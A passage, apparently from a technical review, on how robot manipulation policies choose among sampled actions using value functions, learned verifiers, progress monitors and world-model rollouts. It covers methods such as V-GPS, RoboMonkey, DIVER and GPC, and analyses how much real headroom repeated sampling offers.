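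Closed-loop tests on 24 tasks gave similar results. With one sample per decision, 65.9% of episodes succeeded. With four samples and any of 17 scorers, the success rate was between 64.3% and 66.8%, and no scorer was clearly better or worse than the single sample. Two of the vision-language scorers often made no choice because they gave all four candidates the same rating, one in 60% of decisions and the other in 79%.

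Yuan and colleagues also reran whole episodes from the same starting scene. The first run succeeded in 64.3% of 720 scenes, and at least one of 16 runs succeeded in 77.4%. A scorer that chooses one action can't achieve all of this gain, because each new run brings new random noise at every later decision. That noise also affects what happens after each candidate in a branching experiment.

### Separating good candidates from lucky ones

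Gao and colleagues objected in October 2026 that running each candidate to the end only once does not separate the candidate's quality from later luck. Suppose that 16 candidates are equally good, each with an independent 20% chance of success. At least one succeeds 97% of the time, so an outcome oracle would score 97% and random choice 20%, even though no candidate is better than another.

Yuan and colleagues used the same sequence of random seeds after every candidate, but this doesn't remove the problem. Once two candidates have left the arm in slightly different places, the same noise can help one and hurt the other.

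The remedy is to run each candidate several times and judge it on runs that played no part in choosing it. In this invented example, four candidates from one state have four continuations each:

| Candidate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | failure |
| B | failure | failure | failure | success |
| C | failure | success | failure | failure |
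| D | failure | failure | success | failure |

Six of the 16 runs succeed, so a random choice succeeds 37.5% of the time. Every column contains a success, so the single-run oracle, which takes one column at a time, scores 100%. This is an apparent headroom of 62.5 points over random choice.

The *held-out oracle* sets each column aside in turn, picks the candidate with the most successes in the other three, and checks that candidate in the column set aside. Here it picks A every time. A succeeds in runs 1, 2 and 3 and fails in run 4, so the held-out oracle scores 75%, a gain of 37.5 points.

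Swapping the results of A and B in run 1 still leaves a success in every column, so the single-run oracle still scores 100%. But A and B now have two successes each, and the held-out oracle drops to zero because whichever candidate has the best record in three runs fails in the fourth. Shuffling the outcomes within a column never changes the single-run oracle's score, so that score can't show whether any candidate is consistently better. A score of zero from one small table is partly bad luck, so researchers need to average over many states.

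Let $Y_{cj}$ be 1 if candidate $c$ succeeds in run $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $b(j)$ be the candidate with the best record in all runs except $j$. With J runs, the held-out gain is

$$O^{L} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\,Y_{b(j),j} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} Y_{cj}\right]$$

If several candidates tie for the best record, the formula uses their average outcome. Luck in run $j$ can't inflate the result because run $j$ didn't influence the choice, so on average $O^{L}$ is never higher than the true headroom. It can be lower, because the candidate with the best record over a few runs is often not the best one.

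Gao and colleagues first repeated the earlier experiment on three RoboCasa tasks and found a similar gap, with choosing the best of 16 outcomes raising success from 46.1% to 58.3%. They then ran four more continuations for each candidate at the decision points chosen for follow-up. On these runs, the single-run oracle gained 10.2 points. The held-out oracle, which picks a candidate after seeing three outcomes of each and is scored on a new run, gained 0.9 points, or 9% of the apparent gain (95% interval from about zero to 27%). As the number of candidates grew, the single-run oracle's gain kept rising while the held-out oracle's stayed near zero.

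Three outcomes are weak evidence about a candidate, so the held-out oracle misses some real differences, and the 9% doesn't mean that the other 91% was luck. To narrow the range, the researchers ran 17 continuations per candidate for three world action models on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the object layouts, robot starting positions and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. They also calculated an upper bound, which still includes some luck, by averaging all 17 runs of each candidate and taking the highest average. The points in the two right-hand columns are calculated from their percentages.

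| Model | Single-run oracle's gain | Lower bound on headroom | Upper bound on headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.9 points | 1.9 points (24%) | 4.1 points (52%) |
| Flex-π | 4.3 points | 1.4 points (33%) | 2.8 points (66%) |
| Fast-WAM | 6.4 points | 2.1 points (33%) | 4.0 points (63%) |

Gao and colleagues preregistered a test of whether even the upper bound for Cosmos Policy would stay below half, and it did not. Their objection still holds in a weaker form, since a single run per candidate substantially exaggerates the headroom, but some of the headroom is real.

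The headroom is small because the samples are so alike. On RoboCasa, the gripper positions reached by different samples after 16 steps differed by a median of 0.15 to 0.35 cm. Making the sampler more random didn't create measurable headroom on the stove task where the researchers tried it.

Repeated sampling can work better with other policies. Hsieh and colleagues chose between just two samples from π0.5, using a small network trained on the outcomes of the policy's own episodes. On four simulated tasks, success was 78.8% with one sample, 77.5% with a random pick from two and 82.3% with the trained network. On a real arm, selection raised success from 44.7% to 67.3% over 150 trials per method. Chance could explain the improvement on one of the three real tasks, taking a cube from a drawer, but not the combined improvement. They didn't measure headroom, but a gain this large suggests that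 the two samples often differed in ways that affected success. They had fine-tuned the policy on only a few dozen demonstrations, which may have left its actions more varied. Small gains can also add up over an episode. At eight actions per choice, their simulated episodes of up to 520 steps allow up to 65 choices, whereas the branching experiments measure the effect of changing one.

### What displaced actions add

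Gao and colleagues found much more real headroom when they displaced the policy's chunk. With shifts of about 5 cm, the held-out oracle beat the policy's own chunk by 15.8 points at turning on a stove. With shifts of about 10 cm, it gained between 11 and 13 points on three RoboCasa tasks but less than three on a fourth, moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. On LIBERO-Plus, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 11.2 points across four models. Between 67% and 95% of the single-run oracle's gain remained in the held-out check, compared with at most 22% for ordinary samples with the same number of outcomes per candidate.

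Most shifts lower the success rate, so picking one at random usually hurts. At the largest size, the average displaced chunk succeeded 7 to 14 points less often than the original. No single direction works in every state either. On the stove task, the fixed direction that worked best in other states did no better than the original chunk.

Almost all of the headroom is also in cases where the policy is failing. When the policy's chunk failed in at least one of the runs used for selection, the held-out oracle beat it by 21 to 44 points; otherwise, the gain was roughly zero. A scorer for displaced actions must therefore predict both when the policy is about to fail and which shift would prevent it.

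### Accuracy across states and within a state

The value head of Cosmos Policy seems well suited to this job. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,200 of the policy's own episodes, it distinguished promising states from hopeless ones with an AUROC of up to 0.90. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen state that leads to success scores higher than a randomly chosen state that leads to failure, and 0.5 is chance.

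Within one state, however, its ranking of candidates was almost unrelated to their outcomes. For ordinary samples, Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an unrelated one, stayed between −0.05 and 0.05. It averaged 0.01 over eleven test conditions on RoboCasa.

The two results are compatible because, as with progress predictors, telling different situations apart is easier than comparing action chunks from the same state. A cup in the gripper looks very different from a cup on the floor, and pairs like that dominate an AUROC computed across episodes. A value head can therefore predict success well from the situation alone, without accounting for what the candidate chunk changes.

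The reverse is possible too. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a score learned from demonstrations can rank actions perfectly within each state and still be useless for comparing states. The score is an energy, for which lower is better:

$$E(a,s) = -\frac{Q^{*}(s,a)}{\alpha} + c(s)$$

$Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the true value of action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $c(s)$ is an unknown number that depends only on the state. Subtracting the energies of two actions in the same state cancels $c(s)$ and leaves their true difference in value, up to scale. If the actions are in different states, the $c(s)$ terms remain. Demonstrations show which action an expert prefers in a state, but not whether that state is better than another. Comparing actions within a state is enough to choose among candidates, and *ForkCast*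 likewise compares its progress scores only within one decision.

State values can still rank actions if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent tried each of four sampled actions for one step in a copy of its environment, and a critic valued the resulting states. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it executed the action with the highest-valued result, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the four. The critic ranked actions more reliably when their values were further apart. Its ordering was correct 71% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the largest gaps, but only 53% of the time, which is close to chance, in the half with the smaller gaps. The researchers estimated the correct order from three continuations per action, so some of the apparent errors may come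 from those estimates.

Gao and colleagues found that bad predictions didn't explain the poor ranking in Cosmos Policy, since the value head did no better when it scored the real state after the action instead of the imagined one. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal features, to predict which candidate in a state would succeed. They first subtracted each state's average so that the probe couldn't score well just by separating easy states from hard ones. The probe reached an average ρ of 0.19 over the same eleven conditions with features of the imagined future, and 0.15 with features of the real future. The imagined future therefore contained information about which candidate would succeed that the value head didn't use.

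A ρ of 0.19 is still a weak ranking, and the probe might have relied on the direction of the shift rather than its consequences. To test this, the researchers compared the features that encode the future with those that encode the action. Across twelve conditions with displaced chunks from both benchmarks, the future features reached a correlation of 0.23 and the action features 0.15. The future features kept a correlation of 0.11 after controlling for the action features, while the action features kept only 0.02 after controlling for the future features. The predicted consequences therefore add information beyond the command itself.

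### Departing from the policy only when it is likely to fail

Gao and colleagues first built a selector from such a ranking alone. It could leave the policy's chunk only if another candidate's predicted success was higher by some margin. When they chose the margin by cross-validation, the best setting was never to leave it, because the average shift was so harmful. Their second design splits the decision in two:

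1. A *failure gate* estimates the probability that the policy's own chunk will fail, using features that the model computes while imagining the result of that chunk.
2. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk unchanged.
3. If it is above, the model imagines twelve displaced versions, two sizes in each of six directions, and a linear ranker picks one.

The gate only has to evaluate a state, which learned models do well. The ranker was trained on branching data, in which the simulator ran the original chunk and all twelve shifts from each state. The selector runs at steps 0, 32 and 64 of an episode, and the policy acts alone otherwise.

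On 400 new starting states, the selector improved success by 2.0 points per decision, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.4. A random shift with the same gate lowered success by 1.9 points, and the best fixed shift from the training data raised it by 0.1. The ranker was therefore necessary for the improvement, even though its ranking is weak.

In closed loop, the selector raised success on new episodes of the training tasks from 76.9% to 81.6%. All of the improvement came from episodes that started with the robot in an unusual position, where success rose from 65.1% to 75.8%. In episodes with unusual object layouts, the policy alone already succeeded 88.6% of the time, and adding the selector gave 87.4%, a difference within chance. The selector also does some harm, since 59 of the paired runs succeeded only without it, compared with 127 that succeeded only with it.

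On tasks absent from the selector's training, success rose from 62.6% to 69.8%. The underlying policy was the same, so only the gate and the ranker were new to these tasks. This 7.2-point gain is best compared with the selector's 10.7-point gain on its training tasks from unusual starting positions, because this test used only such positions. A selector trained on all the tasks reached 76.0% on the same episodes, so about half of that selector's gain carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Success improved on 30 of the 40 tasks.

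The gate also saves computation. On the training tasks, the selector added an average of 17.5 imagined outcomes per episode to the policy's 12 queries. In an offline test, imagining the shifts at every decision gained only 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the gated version, because it gave the ranker more chances to replace a good chunk with a bad one. A ranker that used only the current state and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points in the same test, so most of the benefit on familiar tasks didn't require imagining the outcome.

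## Scoring an action directly, without simulating its outcome

A direct scorer, which rates an action without predicting its outcome, usually has to learn from its training data which actions tend to work. Developers have tried several training signals, and the choice of signal largely determines which mistakes the scorer can correct.

### V-GPS and the value of an action

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) developed V-GPS after studying how Octo, an open robot policy, fails. The robot gripped a slippery plastic pepper at a bad point, dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi until the arm had drifted past the pot. Each time, it reached for the right object but grasped it poorly or released it at the wrong time, so choosing a better action from the policy's own samples might have prevented the failure.

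V-GPS makes this choice with a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of future reward that it learns by *offline reinforcement learning*, meaning from recorded episodes, without trying any actions on a robot. The demonstrations contain no rewards, so the researchers give the last three steps of each one a reward of 0 and every earlier step −1. If the robot collects *k* rewards of −1 before it reaches those last steps, the discounted total is

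$$Q = -\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.98$, an action 50 steps from the end has a value of −31.8 and one 100 steps away has a value of −43.4, so a higher value means quicker success.

The network doesn't simply memorise these totals. Its training target for each recorded step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

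Here $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the network, and $a'$ comes from a policy $\pi$ that the algorithm trains alongside the network. Training on this target lets the network combine episodes. If a slow demonstration passes through the same state as a fast one, the slow one's earlier actions can get credit for the faster ending. But $\pi$ may propose an action that no demonstrator tried, and if the network overestimates that action's value, the error enters the targets for earlier steps.

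V-GPS therefore uses Cal-QL, an algorithm with a conservative penalty. It minimises

$$J = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,Q^{\mu}(s,a))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the recorded data and $\alpha$, set to 5, is the weight of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of actions that $\pi$ proposes, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. The last term keeps the values consistent with the targets. $Q^{\mu}$ is the value of a reference policy, and the maximum stops the first term from lowering $Q$ any further once it is below that value. Suppose the reference value is −35 and the network gives an untried grasp −20. Training pushes the grasp's value down, and the push ends at −35. The penalty makes the scorer cautious about such a grasp, but it adds no information about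 whether the grasp works.

At each decision, V-GPS samples $K$ actions from the policy, gives each a score $Q$, and draws one with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. Lowering the temperature $\beta$ favors high-scoring actions more strongly, and in the limit of zero the system always takes the top-scoring one. The researchers used this limit on the real robot, with $K = 50$.

In 120 trials per method across six real tasks, V-GPS raised Octo's success rate from 24% to 44%. Success at putting the mushroom on the cloth rose from 35% to 70%, mainly because the gripper stayed closed longer. The researchers then used the same value function with five policies in SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark built to match real-robot results. One weak version of Octo rose from 2% to 18%, and the other four policies gained one to seven points. These smaller gains are less certain, because the researchers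 tried several values of K and $\beta$ for each policy and reported the best result.

Tests on one simulated task, moving an eggplant into a basket, separated the contributions of policy and scorer. Octo alone succeeded 49% of the time, and so did a random choice among its samples. V-GPS, which used a value function to choose among Octo's samples, reached 84%. The same value function never succeeded when the candidates were random actions. The policy $\pi$ that Cal-QL trained with this value function also failed every time because it kept the gripper open, even though the value function could pick good actions from Octo's samples.

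### RoboMonkey and the distance from a demonstration

RoboMonkey uses a simpler training signal, namely how close an action is to what a human demonstrator did. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, generate the training data automatically:

1. They take a recorded state together with the demonstrator's action.
2. A policy samples many actions for that state, and a clustering algorithm reduces them to a few distinct ones.
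3. For every pair of these, the researchers compute each action's root-mean-square error (RMSE), its average distance from the demonstrator's action, and label the closer action as the better one.

This produced 20 million comparisons from one robot dataset, without human labels. The verifier, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, learns to give the better action *W* a higher score than the worse action *L*. Its loss is

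$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(R(s,W) - R(s,L) - \alpha\,(\Delta^{*}-\hat{\Delta})^2\Big)$$

$R$ is the score, $\Delta^{*}$ is the true difference in error between the two actions, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the difference between their scores. The squared term trains the verifier to learn how much better one action is, as well as which one is better. Giving this term a weight of 0.1 raised the verifier's F1 from 0.83 to 0.85.

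On the real robot, RoboMonkey generates 16 candidate actions by randomly perturbing five samples from OpenVLA. The gripper command is set by a majority vote among the original five samples, so it is the same in all 16 candidates. The verifier can therefore correct the hand's movement but not the timing of its release. V-GPS made its largest gains by correcting mistimed releases.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues compared scorers by having each choose among 64 actions sampled from OpenVLA in each of 1,000 recorded states. RoboMonkey's choices had 21% lower error than OpenVLA's default action, compared with 6% for V-GPS. V-GPS also got worse with more than eight samples, because a larger set was more likely to include an action that its value function overrated.

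This test favours RoboMonkey, which learned to minimise this same error on comparisons built from the same dataset. V-GPS learned to predict how soon the task will succeed, which this error doesn't measure. The same error can also matter more at some moments than at others. If the hand is 2 cm off course halfway to the cup, the next chunk can correct it, but if it is 2 cm off at the handle, the grasp fails. A low error can also mean little. In the same work, a selector that knows the demonstrator's action and picks the closest of more than 100 uniformly random actions gets a lower error than OpenVLA, even though random actions are not a practical way to control a robot.

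The closed-loop results are better evidence. On four SIMPLER tasks, RoboMonkey succeeded 47.5% of the time, about nine points more than OpenVLA alone. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, it succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA. After the researchers fine-tuned both the policy and the verifier for LIBERO-Long, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%, though three of the ten tasks changed by at most one point. Training the verifier on more comparisons also raised the average success rate on SIMPLER from 37.5% to 46.3%.

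V-GPS did worse than OpenVLA alone in both the SIMPLER and the real-robot comparison. On the real robot, it succeeded in 30% of 40 trials, only two fewer successes than OpenVLA alone. Kwok, Agia and colleagues also ran V-GPS on the real robot with ten candidates at a temperature of 1, whereas its developers had used 50 and always executed the best. When Zhang and Shah retrained V-GPS on data from their own type of robot, it raised average success from about 37% to about 46%.

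### VERITAS and a path drawn in the image

Zhang and Shah built VERITAS, a scorer that needs no additional training. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model looks at the camera image and proposes a path for the gripper as a series of points in that image. At each decision, the system calculates where each candidate would move the gripper, projects those positions into the image, and scores the candidate by how close the positions stay to the path. It predicts the gripper's movement from the commands, but does not predict what happens to the objects.

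VERITAS raised average success to 58% in the same real-robot comparison of four tasks with 50 trials each. In simulation, the gains levelled off beyond eight samples. Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the system queries the vision-language model only at the start. The path stays fixed afterwards, so if the cup rolls away, the candidate that heads for the cup's old position still scores highest. The distance from the path also doesn't depend on whether the fingers close on the cup.

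The researchers also fine-tuned the policy on the successful episodes that VERITAS had produced. In simulation, fine-tuning raised the policy's average success without a scorer by 9.7 points, so part of the benefit can remain after the extra sampling stops.

### DIVER and the decisions that matter

Demonstrations rarely show a robot failing, but a policy produces many failures when it runs by itself. DIVER, the classifier from Park and colleagues whose score is a log-ratio of successes to failures, learns from these runs. Its labels are crude because every step of a failed episode counts as a failure, including a long uneventful reach before the mistake. Most of the data comes from such uneventful steps, where the policy's samples are nearly identical and the choice between them hardly matters.

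DIVER gives more weight to the steps where the samples disagree. At each recorded step, the policy samples 32 chunks, and the method takes the internal features that the policy computes for each of them. Their average variance is the step's *criticality*, $u_t$. The weight is

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\beta\,\frac{u_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of criticality within the episode, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A step one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.65, and one equally far below gets 0.61. The weights multiply the classifier's ordinary loss. They don't repair the labels, and a wrongly labelled step even counts more heavily if the samples disagreed there.

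To test whether disagreement between samples marks important decisions, Park and colleagues used same-state branching to estimate the headroom in 500 simulated states. Disagreement and headroom had a rank correlation of 0.49. The correlation is only moderate, partly because samples can disagree about things that don't affect the result, such as which of two good grasps to use.

The scorer itself is a small network with about 66,000 parameters. Its input is the policy's internal features for a candidate, which already combine the image, the instruction and the action. The researchers compared several versions on 18 RoboCasa tasks, with 16 candidates per decision:

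| Selection rule | Success with π0 | Success with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Random choice | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Classifier with equal weights | 34.9% | 50.6% |
| DIVER with image and raw action as input | 32.4% | 50.2% |
| DIVER with the policy's features | 38.1% | 54.7% |

The weighting added 3.2 points with π0 and 4.1 with π0.5. The researchers chose DIVER's settings on RoboCasa with π0.5, which may inflate the result there, but they found gains elsewhere with the same settings. On LIBERO-Long with 32 candidates, success rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with π0 and from 93.5% to 97.5% with π0.5. On a real arm, success rose from 58.3% to 71.9% over 96 trials, compared with 65.6% for the classifier with equal weights.

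These gains are much larger than those from scoring ordinary samples of Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa, where the candidates were nearly interchangeable. The training signal may explain part of the difference, but scoring also helps only when the candidates differ in quality, which apparently happens more often with π0.5.

### Scoring the change that an action makes

A direct score can also determine how much of a chunk to execute. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small monitor to a world action model. The robot executes the first few actions of a chunk, and the monitor then predicts how far the task will have progressed after the next few. If the predicted progress is too slow, the system discards the rest of the chunk and generates a new one.

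The monitor's inputs include the current image, the instruction, the next $n_t$ actions and its previous estimate $v_{t-1}$. It outputs $v_t$, the expected progress between 0 and 1 after those actions. The system compares the predicted rate of progress with the rate that the robot needs to finish on time:

$$\rho^{cur} = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{n_t}, \qquad \rho^{need} \approx \frac{1-v_{t-1}}{\bar{T}-u_t}$$

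Here $\bar{T}$ is the average length of a demonstration and $u_t$ is the number of steps taken. The full formula also prevents the required rate from becoming too small and the denominator from reaching zero when an episode runs over time. Suppose demonstrations take 200 steps, and after 100 steps the progress estimate is 0.50. If the next ten actions would raise the estimate to 0.53, the predicted rate is 0.003 per step, but the robot needs 0.005 to finish by step 200. The ratio is 0.6, and without further adjustment, any ratio below 1 triggers replanning.

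Choosing among candidates requires only the order of their scores, but this rule uses the size of the scores, so the monitor needs calibration. The system divides the ratio by two factors. The first follows the ratio's recent values, and the system adjusts the second after each episode according to how often the robot has been succeeding. With the first factor, the rule can detect a slowdown within an episode but may accept progress that is slow throughout. For example, if the ratio stays at 0.3, the first factor also settles near 0.3, and the chunk passes.

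On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, the monitor raised success from 91.7% to 92.9% in the standard scenes and from 91.2% to 91.5% in randomised ones. Replanning twice as often on a fixed schedule didn't help, even though it called the model more often than the monitor did. Some tasks gained much more than the average. Success at opening a microwave, for example, rose from 53% to 83%. On LIBERO, success stayed at 97.25% while the average number of model calls per episode fell from 14.9 to 12.5. On a real robot, success at packing hand cream, the hardest of three tasks, rose from 50% to 63% over 30 trials, a difference of four trials.

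The monitor's training labels are based on elapsed time. To find out when such labels fail, Ye and colleagues appended a reversed copy to each recording of a robot picking up drinks. Every scene then appeared twice with different labels, and the monitor learned nothing usable. A task in which later scenes look like earlier ones, such as wiping a table back and forth, would need another kind of label.

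Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers apply a similar idea to language-model reasoning. They score each step of a solution by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.3, while a step that leaves it at 0.8 scores zero. *TokenPB* (2026) similarly defines the utility of a robot action as the change in task progress, but drops the starting value because all the candidates share it. Subtracting the starting value matters when a search compares steps from several partial solutions, because otherwise a step would get credit for the good position it started from.

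### Letting the score shape the action

With diffusion and flow-matching policies, a scorer can evaluate candidate actions before denoising is finished. *FM-Steer* samples several partly denoised proposals, estimates the value of each, and keeps the best. A smaller, faster network then completes the denoising while the robot moves. The method still selects from a list, but it avoids fully denoising proposals that it would discard. However, the scorer has to evaluate actions that still contain noise.

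The score can also change the action itself, as in gradient search. At each denoising step, the system adds a push in the direction that raises the predicted value. In its simplest form, one step is

$$a_{\tau+\delta} = a_\tau + \delta\,\big[v(a_\tau,s) + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a_\tau)\big]$$

where $v$ is the policy's own denoising direction, $\delta$ the step size and $\eta$ the strength of the push. ProgressVLA, as Ye and colleagues describe it, steers a diffusion policy in this way with a progress estimator. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) lists the settings for a method called T2S, which applies the gradient at every denoising step and limits its length to 1. In *EVE* (2025), several verifiers together propose a correction, and the system guides the denoising towards the corrected action.

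Steering by gradient increases the damage that a wrong score can do. In the cup example, the scorer overrated the rim pinch. If the policy had sampled only the two good grasps and the cautious approach, a best-of-N system couldn't have pinched the rim. A gradient could still move the side grasp towards the rim, because it moves actions towards higher predicted scores even when those scores are wrong. It may also take the action away from the policy's samples into a region where the scorer has seen few examples. The policy's own term in the equation pulls the action back, and limiting the gradient's length limits how far each step can move it, but neither makes the score more accurate.

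### Speed, and what the training data leave out

Direct scoring can be fast. In V-GPS, sampling and scoring 50 actions takes 120 milliseconds, compared with 75 for sampling a single action without scoring it. DIVER scores each chunk in less than half a millisecond, while π0.5 takes about 205 milliseconds to sample the 16 chunks. Larger scorers can be slower. RoboMonkey's large verifier limits the system to about 1.5 decisions per second with 16 candidates. Park and colleagues object that size also slows other verifiers built on vision-language models, including RoVer, a robot reward model that checks a policy's actions at inference.

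A direct scorer also doesn't generate images, so it can't be misled by a predicted image that shows the cup standing when it would really fall. But it has to infer the effect of each action from the actions that robots executed in its training data, and each recording shows only what followed one action in a given state. To learn that moving the fingers a centimetre higher would tip the cup, the network needs other episodes in which that happened in a similar scene. RoboMonkey addresses this limitation by labelling actions that no robot executed, but the labels measure only how far those actions are from the demonstration.

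DIVER's results show how hard this inference can be. When trained on 540 π0 episodes with the image and the raw action as input, the classifier reached 32.4%, no better than a random choice. It improved on π0 only when it used features that the policy had learned from far more data.

Scoring the actual outcome doesn't guarantee a better choice either. Park and colleagues ran each π0.5 candidate in the simulator and gave the resulting video to Robometer, the general-purpose progress model, so its scores had no error from predicting the outcome. Its selections succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for DIVER, which had no access to outcomes.

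## Scoring an action by its simulated outcome

A system can use a world model to predict the state after each candidate action and a progress predictor to rate that state, rather than rating the action directly. Even a progress predictor trained only on videos, such as Robometer, can then rank actions, but the predicted images it rates can be wrong.

### How the errors of the two models combine

Let $F$ be the world model, $g$ the progress predictor and $p$ the true progress. The score of an action is $g(F(s,a))$, and it should match $p(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that would really follow. Adding and subtracting $g(s')$ splits the error into two parts:

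$$g(F(s,a)) - p(s') = \big[g(F(s,a)) - g(s')\big] + \big[g(s') - p(s')\big]$$

The second bracket is the predictor's error on the real outcome, and tests on recorded videos measure this error. The first is the change in the rating caused by the world model's mistake. A wrong shadow on the table does not change the rating if $g$ ignores shadows, but misplacing the cup by a centimetre can make a miss look like a grasp.

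In the earlier table, the task was 30% done and the rim pinch would have lowered this to 24%. Suppose $g$ rates a real image of the fallen cup at 26%, an error of two points, but the world model generates an image in which the rim has merged with the fingers, and $g$ rates that image at 44%. The total error is then 20 points, and 18 of them come from using the simulated image. Testing $g$ on real images would reveal only the other two.

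The merged cup is an artefact that no camera records, so it has no true progress value or training label, and $g$ could give it almost any rating. If $g$ scores the merged shape as a firm grip, the system favours an action because the world model predicted its outcome badly. Errors in the world model and $g$ can also cancel, but only for that particular pair, so replacing either model with a more accurate one can make the ranking worse.

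### What the world model learns from

Demonstrations mostly show competent actions, but a planner also has to predict the results of bad ones. In Generative Predictive Control (GPC), Qi and colleagues train the policy on demonstrations alone and the world model on demonstrations plus random exploration, in which people or simple controllers disturb the scene without trying to do the task. The idea comes from system identification, where engineers vary a machine's inputs widely to learn how it responds. For a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the researchers used 500 demonstrations and 3,000 random perturbations. For each real task, they recorded 100 demonstrations and five videos of random play, each several minutes long. Adding the exploration data improved performance on the image-based pushing task by about 10%.

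The image model is trained in two phases. It first learns to predict one image from the last four images and one action. It then predicts 16 images in a row, using its own predictions as inputs, and learns from the errors over the whole sequence. The second phase matches how the planner uses the model.

Saxena, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *SITCOM*, first trained a world model only on single steps, without the second phase, and objects lost their shape in longer rollouts. Training the model on its own predictions helped, but some objects still deformed. The researchers suspect this is because the training data contained only successful episodes, while actions sampled from the policy led to other states.

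*Cosmos Policy* (2026) also describes demonstrations as insufficient for planning and adds episodes that the policy produced, including failures. Fine-tuning on these episodes creates a second copy of the network, with 90% of each training batch devoted to predicting futures and values. The original network still proposes actions and the copy rates them, so the copy has learned from the behaviour of the policy it rates. Random exploration covers a wider range of motions, but a trained policy often misses a grasp by a centimetre, and random exploration rarely produces such a failure.

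### Ranking and refining predicted outcomes

GPC can rank sampled chunks, refine one by gradient search, or refine several and pick the best. Success in the pushing task is the overlap between the block and its target, where 1 is a perfect match. Qi and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from an image how well the block matches its target, and used it to rate the predicted images. The scores below are averages over 100 starting conditions in simulation.

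| Method | Overlap | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.5 s |
| Best of 50 samples | 0.698 | 5.8 s |
| Best of 100 samples | 0.739 | 11.7 s |
| One sample, refined for 25 steps | 0.791 | 39.1 s |
| Ten samples, each refined for 25 steps | 0.882 | 374.1 s |

Refining one sample from the policy worked better than choosing from 100, so there were better pushes nearby that the policy rarely produced. The policy still mattered, because CEM and other searches that started without the policy scored below 0.2. The best result took over six minutes of computation per decision, and the robot executes only nine actions per decision.

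In a simpler version of the task, the world model received the block's exact position instead of images. Predictions then took little enough compute that the system could rank thousands of samples. The policy alone scored 0.812, the best of 100 samples 0.898 and the best of 1,000 samples 0.932. Using 5,000 samples raised the score only to 0.934. Planning with the exact simulator instead of the learned world model scored 0.952, so the world model's errors lowered the score only slightly on this task, which has only one moving object and a goal that the system can measure precisely.

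Folding clothes has no such measure, so the researchers trained the scorer on labels that rise with each successful grasp and move. For simulated tasks, they also tried having GPT-4o select the best of ten candidates from the last predicted image of each. GPC also ran on a real robot, but ten trials per task are too few to show how large the benefit is.

### Combining several predicted futures

A generative world model can predict different futures for the same action. GPC fixes the model's random noise, so every action has one predicted outcome. *Cosmos Policy* predicts three futures for each candidate and estimates the value of each future five times, which gives 15 values. The system checks whether most of these values are above or below a threshold for success, then averages only the values in that majority.

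The majority average protects the score from a few bad predictions, but it also hides real risk. Suppose nine of an action's 15 values are 0.9 and six are 0.1. The majority average is 0.9, while an ordinary average is 0.58. A second action whose 15 values are all 0.85 scores lower, although it succeeds in every prediction. Discarding the six low values is right if they are mistakes, but if they reflect a real chance of dropping the cup, the system picks the riskier action.

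Averaging also can't help much if the value head barely distinguishes candidates from the same state, as in the earlier branching experiments with Cosmos Policy.

### Letting the policy continue in the simulation

A single chunk may end before its consequences are visible, so SITCOM lets the policy react to the predicted scene. The policy, OpenVLA, samples several first actions, and the world model predicts the next image for each. The policy then chooses its most likely action for that image, and the process repeats until each candidate is a sequence of ten actions. A reward function rates the final states, and the robot executes the highest-rated sequence.

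Scoring five candidate actions with a learned world model raised success on four SIMPLER tasks from 48%, for a fine-tuned OpenVLA, to 72%. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator gave 76%. Stacking one block on another improved most, from 17% to 62%.

These results depended on a reward that a real robot wouldn't have. Saxena and colleagues computed it from the simulator's exact state, using the distance from the gripper to the object, the distance from the object to its destination and whether the grasp had succeeded. Using the exact state nearly eliminates the second bracket in the equation above, so the 24-point gain suggests how much a learned world model can contribute when scoring is almost perfect. With only camera images, a learned scorer would have to estimate the same quantities, sometimes from images in which objects are deformed.

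### Following progress back to the action

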